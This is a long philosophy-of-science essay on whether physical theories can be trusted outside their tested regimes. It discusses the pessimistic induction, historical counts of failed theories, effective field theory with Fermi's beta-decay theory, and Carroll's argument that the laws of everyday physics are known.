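James Peebles belonged to the Princeton group that was preparing to look for the cosmic microwave background when Penzias and Wilson found it. In *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, Peebles (2024) sets out four assumptions that he thinks physicists make, usually without saying so. The first is that the world operates by rules that people can discover in successive approximations. The second is that a useful approximation gives reliable predictions that agree with reliable measurements. The third is that physics becomes more complete as independent measurements accumulate and as well-tested theories occasionally turn out to be good approximations to broader ones. The fourth is that research is moving towards a single physical reality that doesn't depend on anyone's mind, though people may never know it completely.

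He calls them assumptions because physicists would change them if the evidence required it. He accepts that nobody can prove them or rule out a different theory that fits the evidence equally well.

Peebles's example of demotion is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. By the 1930s it had worked for undersea telegraph cables and electric streetcars, but it failed inside atoms. He thinks it is misleading to say that atoms falsified the theory, which is a useful approximation that needed improvement. Maxwell's theory is a limiting case of quantum electrodynamics. Quantum electrodynamics is in turn a limiting case of the electroweak theory, which also covers the weak force. The difference between these last two theories becomes large at energies around 100,000 MeV, more than a thousand times the limit Heitler expected.

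Like Rohrlich and Hardin's validity limits, demotion protects a theory where it is already established, but it is less help to someone who wants to use the theory in a new regime. If physicists eventually demote every theory, step 3 of the argument will eventually be true of them all, and the practical question is how soon. In 1934 Bethe could have accepted all four of Peebles's assumptions and still not known whether the theory he was using would start to fail at 70 MeV or at 100,000 MeV. Peebles also says that we don't know for sure that a theory is a good approximation in situations too complicated to test.

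### Are these cases remembered because they succeeded?

Like the failures in the previous section, these successes are a selected group. Alpher and Herman's estimate, for example, is famous because Penzias and Wilson found the radiation. Wigner says he could add to his examples almost indefinitely, but a long list of successes has no more statistical value than a short one unless someone also lists the failures.

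The example of quantum electrodynamics is slightly less open to bias. Before anyone knew the answer, physicists predicted in print that the theory would fail at a particular energy, so nobody can have adjusted the prediction afterwards. But historians may still have chosen to write about this example because the experts were wrong.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because routine successes leave almost no record. Engineers often apply established physics to a bridge or circuit slightly outside the range of earlier ones, and people rarely publish a history of it when it works. Textbooks do cover failures, such as the failure of Newtonian gravity to account fully for Mercury's orbit.

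Gross's account of the Warsaw conference is useful because it covers all nine talks, whether or not their ideas succeeded. Arthur Eddington claimed to have calculated the number of particles in the universe. Oskar Klein came surprisingly close to the modern theory of the forces between particles, but he treated the weak and strong nuclear forces as one. Most of the new theories led to nothing. Heisenberg expected quantum mechanics to fail at small distances, but physicists still use it at much smaller ones. At this meeting, at least, physicists would have done better to extend the theory they had than to trust any of the proposed replacements. But one conference is a very small sample, and this one's title, "New Theories in Physics", attracted speculation.

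Gross concludes that theorists are fairly good at guessing where new physics will appear but bad at guessing what it will be. Heisenberg's mistake is evidence against the first claim.

### What the successes had in common

Many of the successful theories had few adjustable constants. Bethe and Heitler's formula contains only constants that physicists had already measured elsewhere, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the cosmic-ray data. Quantum mechanics needed no new constant for helium. Peebles stresses that fitting a constant to the data tests a theory only weakly, and that the important tests are of the predictions that remain once the constants are fixed.

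Independent methods of measuring the same quantity have also agreed. Peebles takes an example from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who noted that people could measure the speed of light from the motions of planets, from the aberration of starlight, from apparatus on the ground, and from purely electrical and magnetic measurements. In cosmology, the amount of deuterium gives the ratio of ordinary matter to radiation a few minutes after the Big Bang, and the background radiation gives it some 380,000 years later. The two values agree to within a few per cent.

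Some of the theories that failed lacked these features. Experimenters had fitted the two constants in Wien's law to the same kind of measurement that they used to test it, and there was no evidence at all for parity conservation in the weak interactions. But Newton's law and Bohr's theory also failed, although they had the features that made the successful theories look trustworthy. Newton's law has a single constant for the Sun's pull, and six planets gave the same value for it to within 1%. Bohr's theory had no adjustable constants. In 1913 he calculated the main constant of the hydrogen spectrum from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, and came within a few per cent of the measured value.

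The planets' agreement was not evidence against a rival that differs from Newton's law only in strong gravity. The two cosmological measurements are better evidence against rival theories because they depend on different processes, one at about a billion kelvins and the other at about 3,000. An error in the theory would be unlikely to affect both by the same amount.

The number of routes therefore matters less than whether they differ in the quantity that the theory's error depends on. That quantity can be hard to find. Weizsäcker and Williams found it for electrons in lead by analyzing the collision in the electron's rest frame, but nobody found it for gravity before Einstein.

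## Counting the historical record

Finding out how often well-tested theories go wrong requires counting cases, because famous failures and successes can't show the rate. Philosophers have argued over such counts since the early 1980s, mostly to settle the separate question of whether successful theories are true.

### Laudan's list

Scientific realists believe that mature, successful theories are at least approximately true, and that the unobservable things they describe exist. They usually argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of twelve theories that once worked well but whose central ideas, we now think, correspond to nothing real. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that chemists identified with heat) and the ether in which light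 waves were thought to travel. He added that for every highly successful past theory about things that exist, one could find half a dozen about things that don't.

This ratio was a guess. Laudan introduces it with "I daresay" and says earlier in the paper that a proper test would need an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not carry out there.

Many readers took Larry Laudan to be making the pessimistic induction, which infers from the falsity of past theories that present ones are false too. Others think he was attacking only the link between success and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stathis Psillos's version of this second reading. If today's successful theories are roughly true, then many past theories, which contradict them, were not. But those past theories were also successful, so success is not a sign of truth.

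The second reading fits Laudan's text better, because he also argues that a theory can be right and still be unsuccessful. Wegener was right that the continents move, yet by Laudan's account his theory was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years. But this reading still needs some statistics. A few successful but false theories are enough to refute the claim that success guarantees truth, but few realists make that claim. Showing that success is a poor guide to truth requires some idea of how often successful theories are false.

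### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford's argument about overlooked alternatives is also an induction, but from the record of scientists rather than of theories. Past scientists repeatedly missed serious alternatives to their theories, so he infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, uses Bayes' rule to show why this matters. How strongly evidence supports a theory depends on how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false. That depends partly on rivals nobody has thought of, for which nobody can calculate probabilities. In an invented example, a theory starts with a probability of 0.3, its known rivals with 0.3 between them, and all unknown theories with 0.4. The theory predicts the evidence with certainty, the known rivals give it a 1% chance, and we guess 5% for the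 unknown ones. The evidence then raises the theory's probability to 0.93. If somebody now thinks of a new theory that also predicts the evidence with certainty, and we decide that it should have had half of the 0.4, the figure drops to 0.58 without any new evidence.

Rowbottom thinks this challenge needs no induction from history, because anyone who is confident in a theory should be able to give a reason for thinking that no serious rival remains unknown. Leaving out the history makes the challenge harder to refute but also weaker, because without Stanford's cases there is no particular reason to give the unknown theories a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.04.

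Stanford comes closer than Laudan to the argument from theoretical limits. According to Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Stanford allows belief in some predictions of the best theories in unsettled fields but rules it out for many others, especially those about new kinds of phenomena. However, in *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi (2015) accuses Stanford of cherry-picking his historical cases and argues that they fit an optimistic interpretation as well as a pessimistic one.

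### Sampling from dictionaries

*Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* points out that basic statistical inference needs a random sample of independent cases. Laudan's list is not a random sample, because he chose the examples to make a point. Nor are the cases all independent, since two of them, the optical and electromagnetic ethers, were largely abandoned together.

It is also unclear which theories to count. Fahrbach imagines 100 scientific fields, each with exactly one accepted theory at a time. If every field has changed its theory three times, there have been 400 theories and scientists have rejected three quarters of them. If only a third of the fields have ever changed theories, and only once, the rejected share is a quarter. But real fields split and merge, and there is no agreed rule for whether the modern theory of evolution is one theory or several. The definition of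 "success" is just as loose. Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has worked well in a variety of contexts and led to confirmed predictions, and warns that most of science would probably be unsuccessful under a very strict standard.

Moti Mizrahi has tried to replace chosen examples with random samples. In 2013 he collected 124 uses of the word "theory" from dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science, and drew 40 at random. *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* describes a later sample of 40, which he drew from 1,046 entries found by searching for "theory", "entity" and "posit".

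| Sample of 40 | Accepted | Abandoned | Debated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories (2013) | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Theoretical posits (later paper) | 32 | 3 | 5 |

Mizrahi concludes that the "graveyard" of dead theories may be a philosophers' myth. But a blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), notes that three of the four books in the first study seem to be guides to current science, which are much less likely to mention discarded theories. Mizrahi replies that such dictionaries do include some discarded theories, including caloric and phlogiston.

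That isn't enough to make the sample fair. With Fahrbach's 100 fields and three changes of theory in each, a dictionary might list all 100 current theories but only one in seventeen of the 300 rejected ones. Rejected theories would then make up 15% of its entries, the same share as in Mizrahi's first sample, although scientists would have rejected 75% of the theories they had ever held. Even if the books were representative, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 29% with a sample of only 40.

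The second sample also counts as accepted items terms that many theories share, including "atom", "enzyme", "oxidation" and "spinor", which is a mathematical object. A term's survival shows little about whether any theory's predictions held. Mizrahi also searched physics articles and found 42 current posits in 50 results, which he compares with the twelve items on Laudan's list. The comparison is worth very little because Laudan said he could have made the list much longer.

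The blog post adds that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence. It also says that a failure rate of 15% or 27% is too high for the success of a false theory to be called a miracle. Anyone relying on a theory would consider even the lower rate, about one failure in seven, a serious risk.

### The growth of science

Fahrbach argues that the examples are too old. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for about three centuries. If the doubling time is $d$ years, the share of all articles ever published that appeared in the last $t$ years is

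$$1-2^{-t/d}$$

He calculates that scientists have done at least 95% of their work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950. They had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, during the first 5%. Over the last 50 to 80 years, he says, the best theories have been almost entirely stable. His examples include the theory of evolution, $E=mc^2$ and the claim that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases. He expects pessimists to struggle to find even one or two comparable theories that scientists accepted and then dropped in that period.

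There are at least two possible exceptions. Physicists gave up the general conservation of parity in 1957. Laudan mentions, though not in his list, the successful geology that denied until the 1960s that continents move sideways. Fahrbach could tolerate two exceptions, or reply that neither theory was as well supported as $E=mc^2$. But he admits he has no precise definition of a "most successful" theory, and without one it is tempting to exclude a theory from the group because it failed.

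Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls the argument a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, meaning that it assumes our period is specially placed to judge. Earlier scientists could have made the same argument for theories that we now reject. For example, by Fahrbach's formula, with a doubling time of 20 years, scientific work doubled ten times between 1687, when Newton published his theory of gravity, and 1887. About 99.9% of all scientific work up to 1887 was therefore done after Newton published his theory, yet Einstein replaced it in 1915.

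A better defence is that recent evidence is stronger as well as more plentiful. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that the best current theories have had far more predictive success than any refuted theory. This may well be a good reason to think they are closer to the truth. But extra work supports extrapolation only if it reaches the conditions that matter. Physicists, for example, studied beta decay for decades without testing whether it conserves parity.

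### True theories may just have been rare

Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that the pessimistic induction ignores the base rate, which here is the share of all theories that are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the point with a case in which 1 theory in 50 is true, true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 theories:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| All theories | 20 | 980 |
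| Successful theories | 20 | 49 |

Only 20 of the 69 successful theories, or 29%, are true. Yet success is a good test of truth by ordinary standards, because every true theory passes it and only one false theory in twenty does. The same test would produce Laudan's ratio of six to one if 1 theory in 121 were true. If half of all theories were true, 95% of the successful ones would be. A long list of successful false theories may therefore show that true theories used to be rare, without showing that success is a bad sign of truth.

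*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) rejects the charge of fallacy. Mizrahi describes Saatsi as accepting Psillos's kind of reading but adding a statistical inference to it. In 2004, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender extended the base-rate problem to the realists' miracle argument, which moves from "false theories rarely succeed" to "successful theories are probably true". That step needs the same unknown base rate. Magnus and Callender concluded that arguments about science as a whole were making no progress and that philosophers should discuss particular theories. This seems right, since nobody has a list of all the theories ever proposed, including the ones that failed immediately.

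Someone who wants to extrapolate a theory is in a slightly better position. They need to know how often theories that were accurate in their tested regime remained accurate in the next one, and experiments eventually show whether each theory did. Historians could therefore count these extensions without deciding which theories are true. Mizrahi counts theories and posits, while Fahrbach looks at whether theories have survived. In a count of extensions, Newton's theory would appear many times, with Neptune among the successes and Mercury among the failures.

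To avoid favoring famous cases, such a count would have to start from predictions that scientists published before anyone knew the results. It would also need a rule for how large a step counts as a new regime, and a stated tolerance for error. Somebody would then have to decide whether each failure was the theory's fault. Rowbottom points out that the predictive power of classical mechanics remained unclear for at least a century after Newton because physicists had not yet developed the models and mathematics to apply it. Someone who counted too early could blame a theory for a prediction that nobody yet knew how to derive from it.

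### A false theory can still predict well

The pessimistic induction is about whether theories are true, and the argument from theoretical limits is about whether their predictions hold in new conditions, so the same case can support one and count against the other. Laudan's best example of a successful theory is the wave theory of light, from which physicists correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. The case is awkward for realists because the theory assumed an ether, which does not exist. But it also counts against the argument from theoretical limits, because a surprising prediction held in a situation where the theory had not been tested.

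The same is true of a longer list by Peter Vickers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces. Its twenty cases are of false or arguably false theories that led to correct predictions, such as Bohr's of the spectral lines of ionised helium and Dirac's of the positron. Realists have to explain these cases away, but they help someone defending extrapolation. We can't calculate a success rate from them, because Vickers chose them for their successes.

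Approximate truth does not guarantee accurate predictions. Laudan considers a definition, in the spirit of Popper, on which a theory is approximately true if it implies more truths than falsehoods. Such a theory could still be wrong about every consequence that anyone has tested. He knew of no realist definition that ruled this out.

Realists have mostly answered the pessimistic induction by limiting their belief to part of a theory. Philip Kitcher and Psillos recommend believing only the parts that produced the theory's successes, and they try to show that later theories kept those parts. John Worrall, reviving an idea of Henri Poincaré's, recommends believing only the mathematical structure. For example, Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived in Maxwell's theory, although Fresnel had explained them with an ether.

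These replies help explain why old successes last, but they are very little help in judging how far a theory's predictions reach. The inverse-square law contributed most to the success of Newton's theory, yet it was the part that failed for Mercury. The structure of Fresnel's equations survived a change of theory, but the equations assume that a material responds in proportion to the electric field of the light, which is only an approximation for weak light. In 1961 Peter Franken's group at the University of Michigan sent an intense red laser beam through quartz and detected faint ultraviolet light at half the wavelength, which a strictly proportional response cannot produce.

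Under a refinement by Vickers and Mario Alai, a hypothesis does not deserve belief if it contributed to a success only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. "Newton's law holds wherever anyone has tested it" is weaker than Newton's law and is enough for every success in the tested regime. Applied strictly, their rule therefore gives no reason to believe the law anywhere else. Realists would probably object that the restricted claim is artificial and explains less, but that objection relies on more than the theory's record of successes.

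### Stability without truth

Hoyningen-Huene (2013), in *The Ultimate Argument Against Convergent Realism and Structural Realism*, disputes the realist view that entities or equations are probably real if successive theories keep them while making better predictions. He argues that the theories could be converging on a limit theory that is extremely accurate but fundamentally false, and imagines one whose predictions are all correct to one part in $10^{100}$. He calls this the impasse objection because scientists could not get from that theory to the true one by gradual improvements.

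A realist may answer that such accuracy would be a miracle if the theory were false. Hoyningen-Huene replies that the miracle argument works, if at all, only for predictions that nobody used in building the theory, and we don't know whether the limit theory would make any. A realist could point to theories already in the sequence that have made such predictions. Hoyningen-Huene answers that convergence on a very accurate limit would explain the success of these predictions too, whether or not the limit is true.

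He also rejects the complaint that this is only general scepticism, like doubting that the external world exists. He objects to one specific step, which is inferring what a sequence converges on from the fact that it converges. He gives an example from the 1970s, when physicists trusted certain predictions because several apparently different models in statistical physics agreed on them. In 1977 Rodney Baxter showed that most of the models were special cases of a single more general one, so their agreement lost its value as evidence.

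A theory as accurate as the one he imagines would be perfectly safe to extrapolate, so his objection as it stands is about truth. The objection is more worrying if the theory's accuracy is limited to the tested regime. The formula for the energy needed to lift a mass, $mgh(1-h/R+h^2/R^2-\dots)$, shows what could happen. At 400 kilometres, keeping one, two and three terms multiplies $mgh$ by 1, 0.937 and 0.941, and the exact factor is 0.941. At the height of a geosynchronous satellite, the corresponding factors are 1, −4.6 and 27, and the exact factor is 0.15. Each version keeps all the terms of the one before and is more accurate near the ground, but less accurate far away. Physical theories need not behave like this series, but steady improvement in one regime is not enough to rule it out.

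### What physicists say they believe

Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, asked readers of the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine* about disputed topics and found that several supposed consensus views had only narrow majorities or none. *Do Physicists Have Faith?* (2026), by one of the survey's authors, reports 1,675 responses and notes that this was an open online survey, not a random sample. Gizmodo's *One of the Largest Physics Surveys Ever Finds No One Agrees* reports that the society also invited science enthusiasts, so some respondents may not have been physicists.

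About 68% of the physicists surveyed said that the Big Bang means the universe evolved from a hot, dense state, without implying that time began there. No other answer passed two thirds. Semafor reports that 20% took the Big Bang as the beginning of time. The University of Waterloo's *Largest-ever survey of physicists puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny* reports 51% support for inflation, a very rapid early expansion. String theory was the most popular route to a quantum theory of gravity, with 19%.

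The *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) is much smaller. It had about 90 votes on each question, and some people voted more than once. Inflation got 40%. *Nature* surveyed researchers about quantum mechanics and, according to The Debrief, received just over 1,100 replies to more than 15,000 invitations. Of the respondents, 36% said that the wavefunction, the theory's central mathematical object, represents something real, and 47% called it only a useful tool.

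These numbers are weak evidence about how far physicists trust their theories' predictions. Someone who regards the wavefunction as a tool may still trust quantum mechanics to predict the result of every experiment anyone could perform. The Big Bang question is more relevant, because general relativity, extrapolated far enough back, leads to a first moment. Most respondents did not equate the Big Bang with that moment. Some may have doubted that the theory applies that far back, and others may only have been saying how they use the term. Agreement among the respondents would not have settled the matter either. In the mid-1930s, a survey of physicists studying cosmic rays would probably have found that a large majority thought quantum electrodynamics failed at high energies.

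## Theories that indicate their own limits

In the 1930s, physicists had to guess where quantum electrodynamics would stop working, and most of them guessed wrong. Since the 1970s they have had a more systematic method, effective field theory, for estimating how large a theory's errors should be in untested conditions. If the method works, it gives a reason to trust some theories beyond the conditions in which they were tested, without counting the successes and failures of past theories.

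### How unknown processes become measured constants

Fluid theory can ignore individual molecules because their collisions affect the flow in a pipe through a few measurable quantities, such as density and viscosity. The molecules' other effects shrink as the pipe gets wider relative to the gaps between them. Effective field theory treats particles in much the same way. The unknown details are at short distances, which correspond to high energies because probing finer detail requires particles with shorter wavelengths and therefore more energy.

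A physicist builds an effective field theory in four steps:

1. Choose a range of energies, and list the particles that matter there and the symmetries that their interactions seem to obey.
2. Write down every interaction between those particles that the symmetries allow. There are infinitely many.
3. Sort the interactions by how their effects depend on energy. At an energy $E$ well below the cutoff $\Lambda$, nearly all of them contribute about $c\,(E/\Lambda)^n$, where $c$ is a pure number and $n$ is a positive whole number that depends on the form of the interaction.
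4. Drop the interactions that are too small to matter at the required accuracy, and measure the constants in the rest.

If $E$ is 1% of the cutoff and $c$ is close to 1, an interaction with $n=2$ contributes about one part in 10,000, and one with $n=4$ about one part in 100 million. A few measured constants are therefore enough for accurate predictions, even though the full list of constants is infinite.

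At low energies, the main effect of processes above the cutoff is to change the values of these constants. Dougherty, in *Effective and selective realisms*, explains why physicists needed such a method. To calculate the probability of a collision's outcome, they add up contributions from every sequence of events that could lead to it, including events with unlimited energy. These sums come out infinite. Kenneth Wilson showed in the early 1970s that physicists can stop adding at the cutoff. Moving the cutoff changes both the sums and the constants, but the changes cancel in any prediction for energies well below it. The renormalization group is the procedure for lowering the cutoff step by step. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski used it to show, for a simple type of field, that a wide range of high-energy theories have the same form at low energies and differ only in a few constants.

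The method also works outside particle physics. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, applies it to Newton's law of gravity, so that the acceleration towards a mass $M$ becomes

$$\frac{GM}{r^2}\left(1+a_1\frac{r_0}{r}+a_2\frac{r_0^2}{r^2}+\dots\right)$$

where $r_0$ is a limiting distance and the $a$'s are pure numbers. Far outside $r_0$ only the first terms matter. Close to $r_0$ all of them do, and since nobody can measure infinitely many constants, the theory can no longer predict anything. The excess motion of Mercury's orbit corresponds to an $a_1r_0$ of about 9 kilometres, so a physicist who assumed that $a_1$ was 1 would have put the limit at 9 kilometres for a body with the Sun's mass. The actual $r_0$, according to general relativity, is 3 kilometres.

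Newton's original law contains no such distance because, as Rivat points out, making a length out of $G$ and some masses also requires a speed. He therefore distinguishes theories with "intrinsic" limitations, whose structure contains a scale at which they are likely to fail, from theories whose failures can be discovered only by measurement. Even for the first kind, estimating the scale from the theory's structure also requires data and the assumption that constants such as $a_1$ are close to 1.

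### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and gives off an electron and a neutrino. He treated the four particles as meeting at a single point, and one constant set the strength of the interaction. According to *The Higgs Boson and its Physics* (2023), the theory correctly predicted how the electrons' energies are distributed, and a similar interaction with the same constant later gave the lifetime of the muon.

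The particles don't actually meet at a point. They exchange a heavy particle, the W boson, whose mass is equivalent to 80.4 GeV (a GeV is a thousand MeV). Apart from a fixed numerical factor, the amplitude, which is the number physicists square to get a probability, is

$$\frac{g^2}{M^2+Q^2}=\frac{g^2}{M^2}\left(1-\frac{Q^2}{M^2}+\frac{Q^4}{M^4}-\dots\right)$$

where $M$ is the mass of the W, $g$ is the strength with which it interacts, and $Q$ is the momentum that passes between the particles, in units of energy. Fermi's constant is the $g^2/M^2$ in front. He left out everything after the 1 in the brackets, and in ordinary beta decay, with a $Q$ of about 1 MeV, the first of these correction terms is less than two parts in ten billion. At higher momentum transfers the amplitude goes wrong as follows:

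| Momentum transfer | Fermi's theory | With the first correction term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GeV | 0.015% too high | 0.000002% too low |
| 10 GeV | 1.5% too high | 0.02% too low |
| 30 GeV | 14% too high | 2% too low |
| 80.4 GeV | Twice the true value | Zero |
| 300 GeV | 15 times the true value | 190 times the true value, with the wrong sign |

When the errors are small, the error in a predicted rate is about twice the error in the amplitude. The correction term greatly reduces the error at 10 GeV but greatly increases it at 300 GeV, like the extra terms in the formula for lifting a mass to the height of a satellite.

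Fitting a constant to a measurement can hide the effect of an unknown process. In Fermi's theory of muon decay, the particles interact at a single point. In fact they exchange a W boson, which changes the muon's lifetime by about one part in a million. But physicists use the measured lifetime to set the value of Fermi's constant, so that value already includes the difference and the theory shows no error.

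Physicists knew decades before they found the W that Fermi's theory could not hold at all energies. Its constant is not a pure number but has units of 1 over energy squared, and the theory's amplitudes grow with the square of the energy. *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009) works this out for a muon neutrino and an electron that turn into a muon and an electron neutrino. The part of the amplitude that describes head-on collisions is

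$$a=\frac{G_F E^2}{\sqrt2\,\pi}\approx\left(\frac{E}{620\ \text{GeV}}\right)^2$$

where $G_F$ is Fermi's constant and $E$ the total energy of the collision. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow $a$ to exceed 1, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 100%. So the theory has to change somewhere below 620 GeV. The exact figure depends on the process and the criterion. *The Higgs Boson at LHC and the Vacuum Stability* (2015) gives about 870 GeV for another version of the limit, and *Probing New Physics* reports that the infinite sums suggested a cutoff of around 300 GeV.

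### A ceiling and not a guarantee

Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found the W in 1983, with a mass of about 80 GeV. Nothing in Fermi's equations indicates a problem at that energy, but the amplitude they predict for a momentum transfer of 80 GeV is already twice the true value. The 620 GeV figure is therefore only an upper limit on the energy at which the theory starts to fail.

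The gap between 80 and 620 GeV depends on how strongly the W interacts. Fermi's constant fixes only the ratio of $g$ to $M$, so the mass of the W is about $123\,g$ GeV, or 80 GeV for the actual $g$ of about 0.65. If $g$ had been 0.1, the W would have had a mass of 12 GeV, and Fermi's theory would have been about 66% too high at 10 GeV instead of 1.5%. Beta decay would have looked the same, and the theory's upper limit would still have been 620 GeV. Assuming that $g$ is close to 1 gives a fairly good estimate of the mass, but low-energy data can confirm the assumption only if they are precise enough to show the correction terms.

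The ceiling also concerns only energy. Fermi's original interaction wrongly conserved parity, and the cobalt-60 experiment that revealed the mistake measured electrons with energies of at most about 0.3 MeV, about two million times below the ceiling. Listing every interaction the symmetries allow is a good way to avoid overlooking one, but only if the symmetries are right. By assuming that parity was conserved, physicists had left out half of the possible interactions.

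Some theories give no useful upper limit on the energies at which they hold, and the absence of a limit is weak evidence that a theory will hold. The constant that sets the strength of quantum electrodynamics, about 1/137, is a pure number, so it can't be converted into an energy. Nothing in the theory's equations shows that it becomes a poor guide at around 100 GeV, where the weak force matters too. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) calculates a limit of $10^{29}$ GeV for neutrinos scattering off electrons when the theory includes the W. This is about ten billion times the energy at which physicists expect gravity to need a quantum theory, so nobody would trust the theory all the way up to that limit.

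In a theory with the W boson but no Higgs boson, the calculated probabilities for two W's to scatter off each other would exceed 100% at roughly 1,000 GeV. Many physicists therefore expected CERN's Large Hadron Collider to find either the Higgs or something else that kept the probabilities from exceeding 100%. Experiments there found the Higgs at 125 GeV, far below that limit.

### Carroll's argument about everyday life

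These examples are about where theories fail. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, uses the same method to argue that one theory will not fail in a particular regime. He calls this theory the Core Theory, a name from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. In outline, the argument is:

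1. There are good reasons to believe that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory, in which every kind of particle belongs to a field.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with all the data from everyday conditions.
3. Within this framework, it could be wrong in only two ways. The known fields could behave differently, or there could be additional fields.
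4. Different behaviour that mattered in everyday life would grossly violate what the framework leads physicists to expect, and experiments limit it too.
5. Experiments also show that any additional fields would be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So there are good reasons to believe that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life.

Carroll's conclusion covers one level of description in one regime, and it leaves out dark matter, black holes and the early universe. Carroll does not mean that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing the particles explains psychology.

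Carroll contrasts the Core Theory with Newton's theory of gravity, which gives no indication of whether it might fail for strong gravity, very weak gravity, high speeds, antimatter, or systems rotating in a certain direction. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so its limits depend on the energy at which individual particles meet. He puts the cutoff at $10^{11}$ electronvolts, or 100 GeV, because experiments have thoroughly explored collisions up to about that energy. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and nuclear fusion in the Sun involves less than $10^8$. He sets the upper limit for everyday life generously, at $10^9$ electronvolts.

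This supports step 4. If the constants are close to 1, the largest neglected terms are typically around $(E/\Lambda)^2$, which is one part in 10,000 at the top of Carroll's everyday range. For the electron in a hydrogen atom, whose momentum corresponds to about 4,000 electronvolts, it is about $10^{-15}$. A constant would have to be nearly a billion times larger than expected to change hydrogen by one part in a million.

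For step 5, Carroll relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose an unknown particle X affects ordinary matter by exchanging some other particle with electrons. The same calculation that describes this process, with the incoming and outgoing particles rearranged, also gives the amplitude for an electron and a positron to annihilate and produce an X and its antiparticle. So if X affects electrons at all strongly, colliders with enough energy should produce it.

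Experimenters at CERN's earlier electron–positron collider looked for such particles indirectly, through the Z boson, a heavy neutral relative of the W. Every additional kind of particle that a Z can decay into shortens its life and widens the spread of its measured energies. The measurements correspond to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and three are known. Carroll infers that no unknown particle lighter than half the mass of the Z interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Any unknown particle that light would then have very little effect on everyday events. Even neutrinos, trillions of which pass through a person's body every second, interact with it only about once in a lifetime.

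The measurement covers only particles that a Z can decay into. It could miss an X that interacts with electrons through some other carrier, so the argument also depends on the direct searches that Carroll cites. Particles too heavy for colliders would have to be rare, because their total mass cannot exceed that of the dark matter. If each had a mass of $10^{11}$ electronvolts, there could be at most about three in every litre of space near the Earth.

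A very light field could escape colliders but still add up to a force between large objects, as gravity does. Experiments on such a "fifth force" leave little room:

| Range of the force | Strongest force still allowed |
|---|---|
| A millimetre or more | A thousandth of gravity |
| A tenth of a millimetre | About the strength of gravity |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | A billion times gravity, or $10^{-27}$ of electromagnetism |
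| The size of an atom | A millionth of electromagnetism |

### What Carroll's argument extrapolates

Carroll's everyday regime lies entirely below the energies that colliders have reached, so he is not extrapolating in energy. But people have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways particles can be arranged, and he expects the Core Theory to hold for a new alloy or organism too. The framework's main contribution is to justify using energy per particle to judge whether the theory applies, so that a new arrangement at familiar energies does not count as a new regime.

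This would be a bad assumption for some other theories. Bohr's theory failed when physicists applied it to atoms with two electrons instead of one, even though the energies were almost the same. Bohr had no way of listing the possible corrections, and no argument that the list was complete. Steven Weinberg gave such an argument for the Core Theory. He argued that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, contains particles at low energies, and doesn't let widely separated events influence each other. The underlying theory could involve strings or a discrete space and still look like a quantum field theory at low energies.

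Weinberg calls this a "folk theorem", since nobody has proved it rigorously, and Carroll grants that each of the assumptions could fail. Quantum mechanics could be incomplete. Locality could be only approximate, and so could Lorentz invariance, the rule from relativity that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. The argument also applies only to weak fields, which excludes black holes. Carroll describes one loophole in particular, a force that depends on how particles are arranged, for example in a brain, and not just on which particles are present. He says nobody seems to have investigated this carefully, and he sees little motivation for it.

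### Is the list of possible theories too short?

Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that the sceptical lesson of past science still applies to such reasoning. The renormalization group shows that many different high-energy theories agree at low energies, but it compares only theories within a certain space of possibilities. The next theory of physics might lie outside that space, in which case physicists would have overlooked a whole class of theories. This is Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives on a larger scale.

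Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, accepts that this is a real difficulty. He is fairly confident that future quantum field theories will belong to the space of theories, but thinks it much less clear whether quantum gravity will. *Challenges to Effective Realism* defends the method partly by appealing to evidence from physics itself. Weinberg's argument is probably the best reply available, because it restricts the successor theory only at low energies. A theory that upset everyday predictions would have to violate quantum mechanics, relativity or locality under everyday conditions, not just be strange at high energies.

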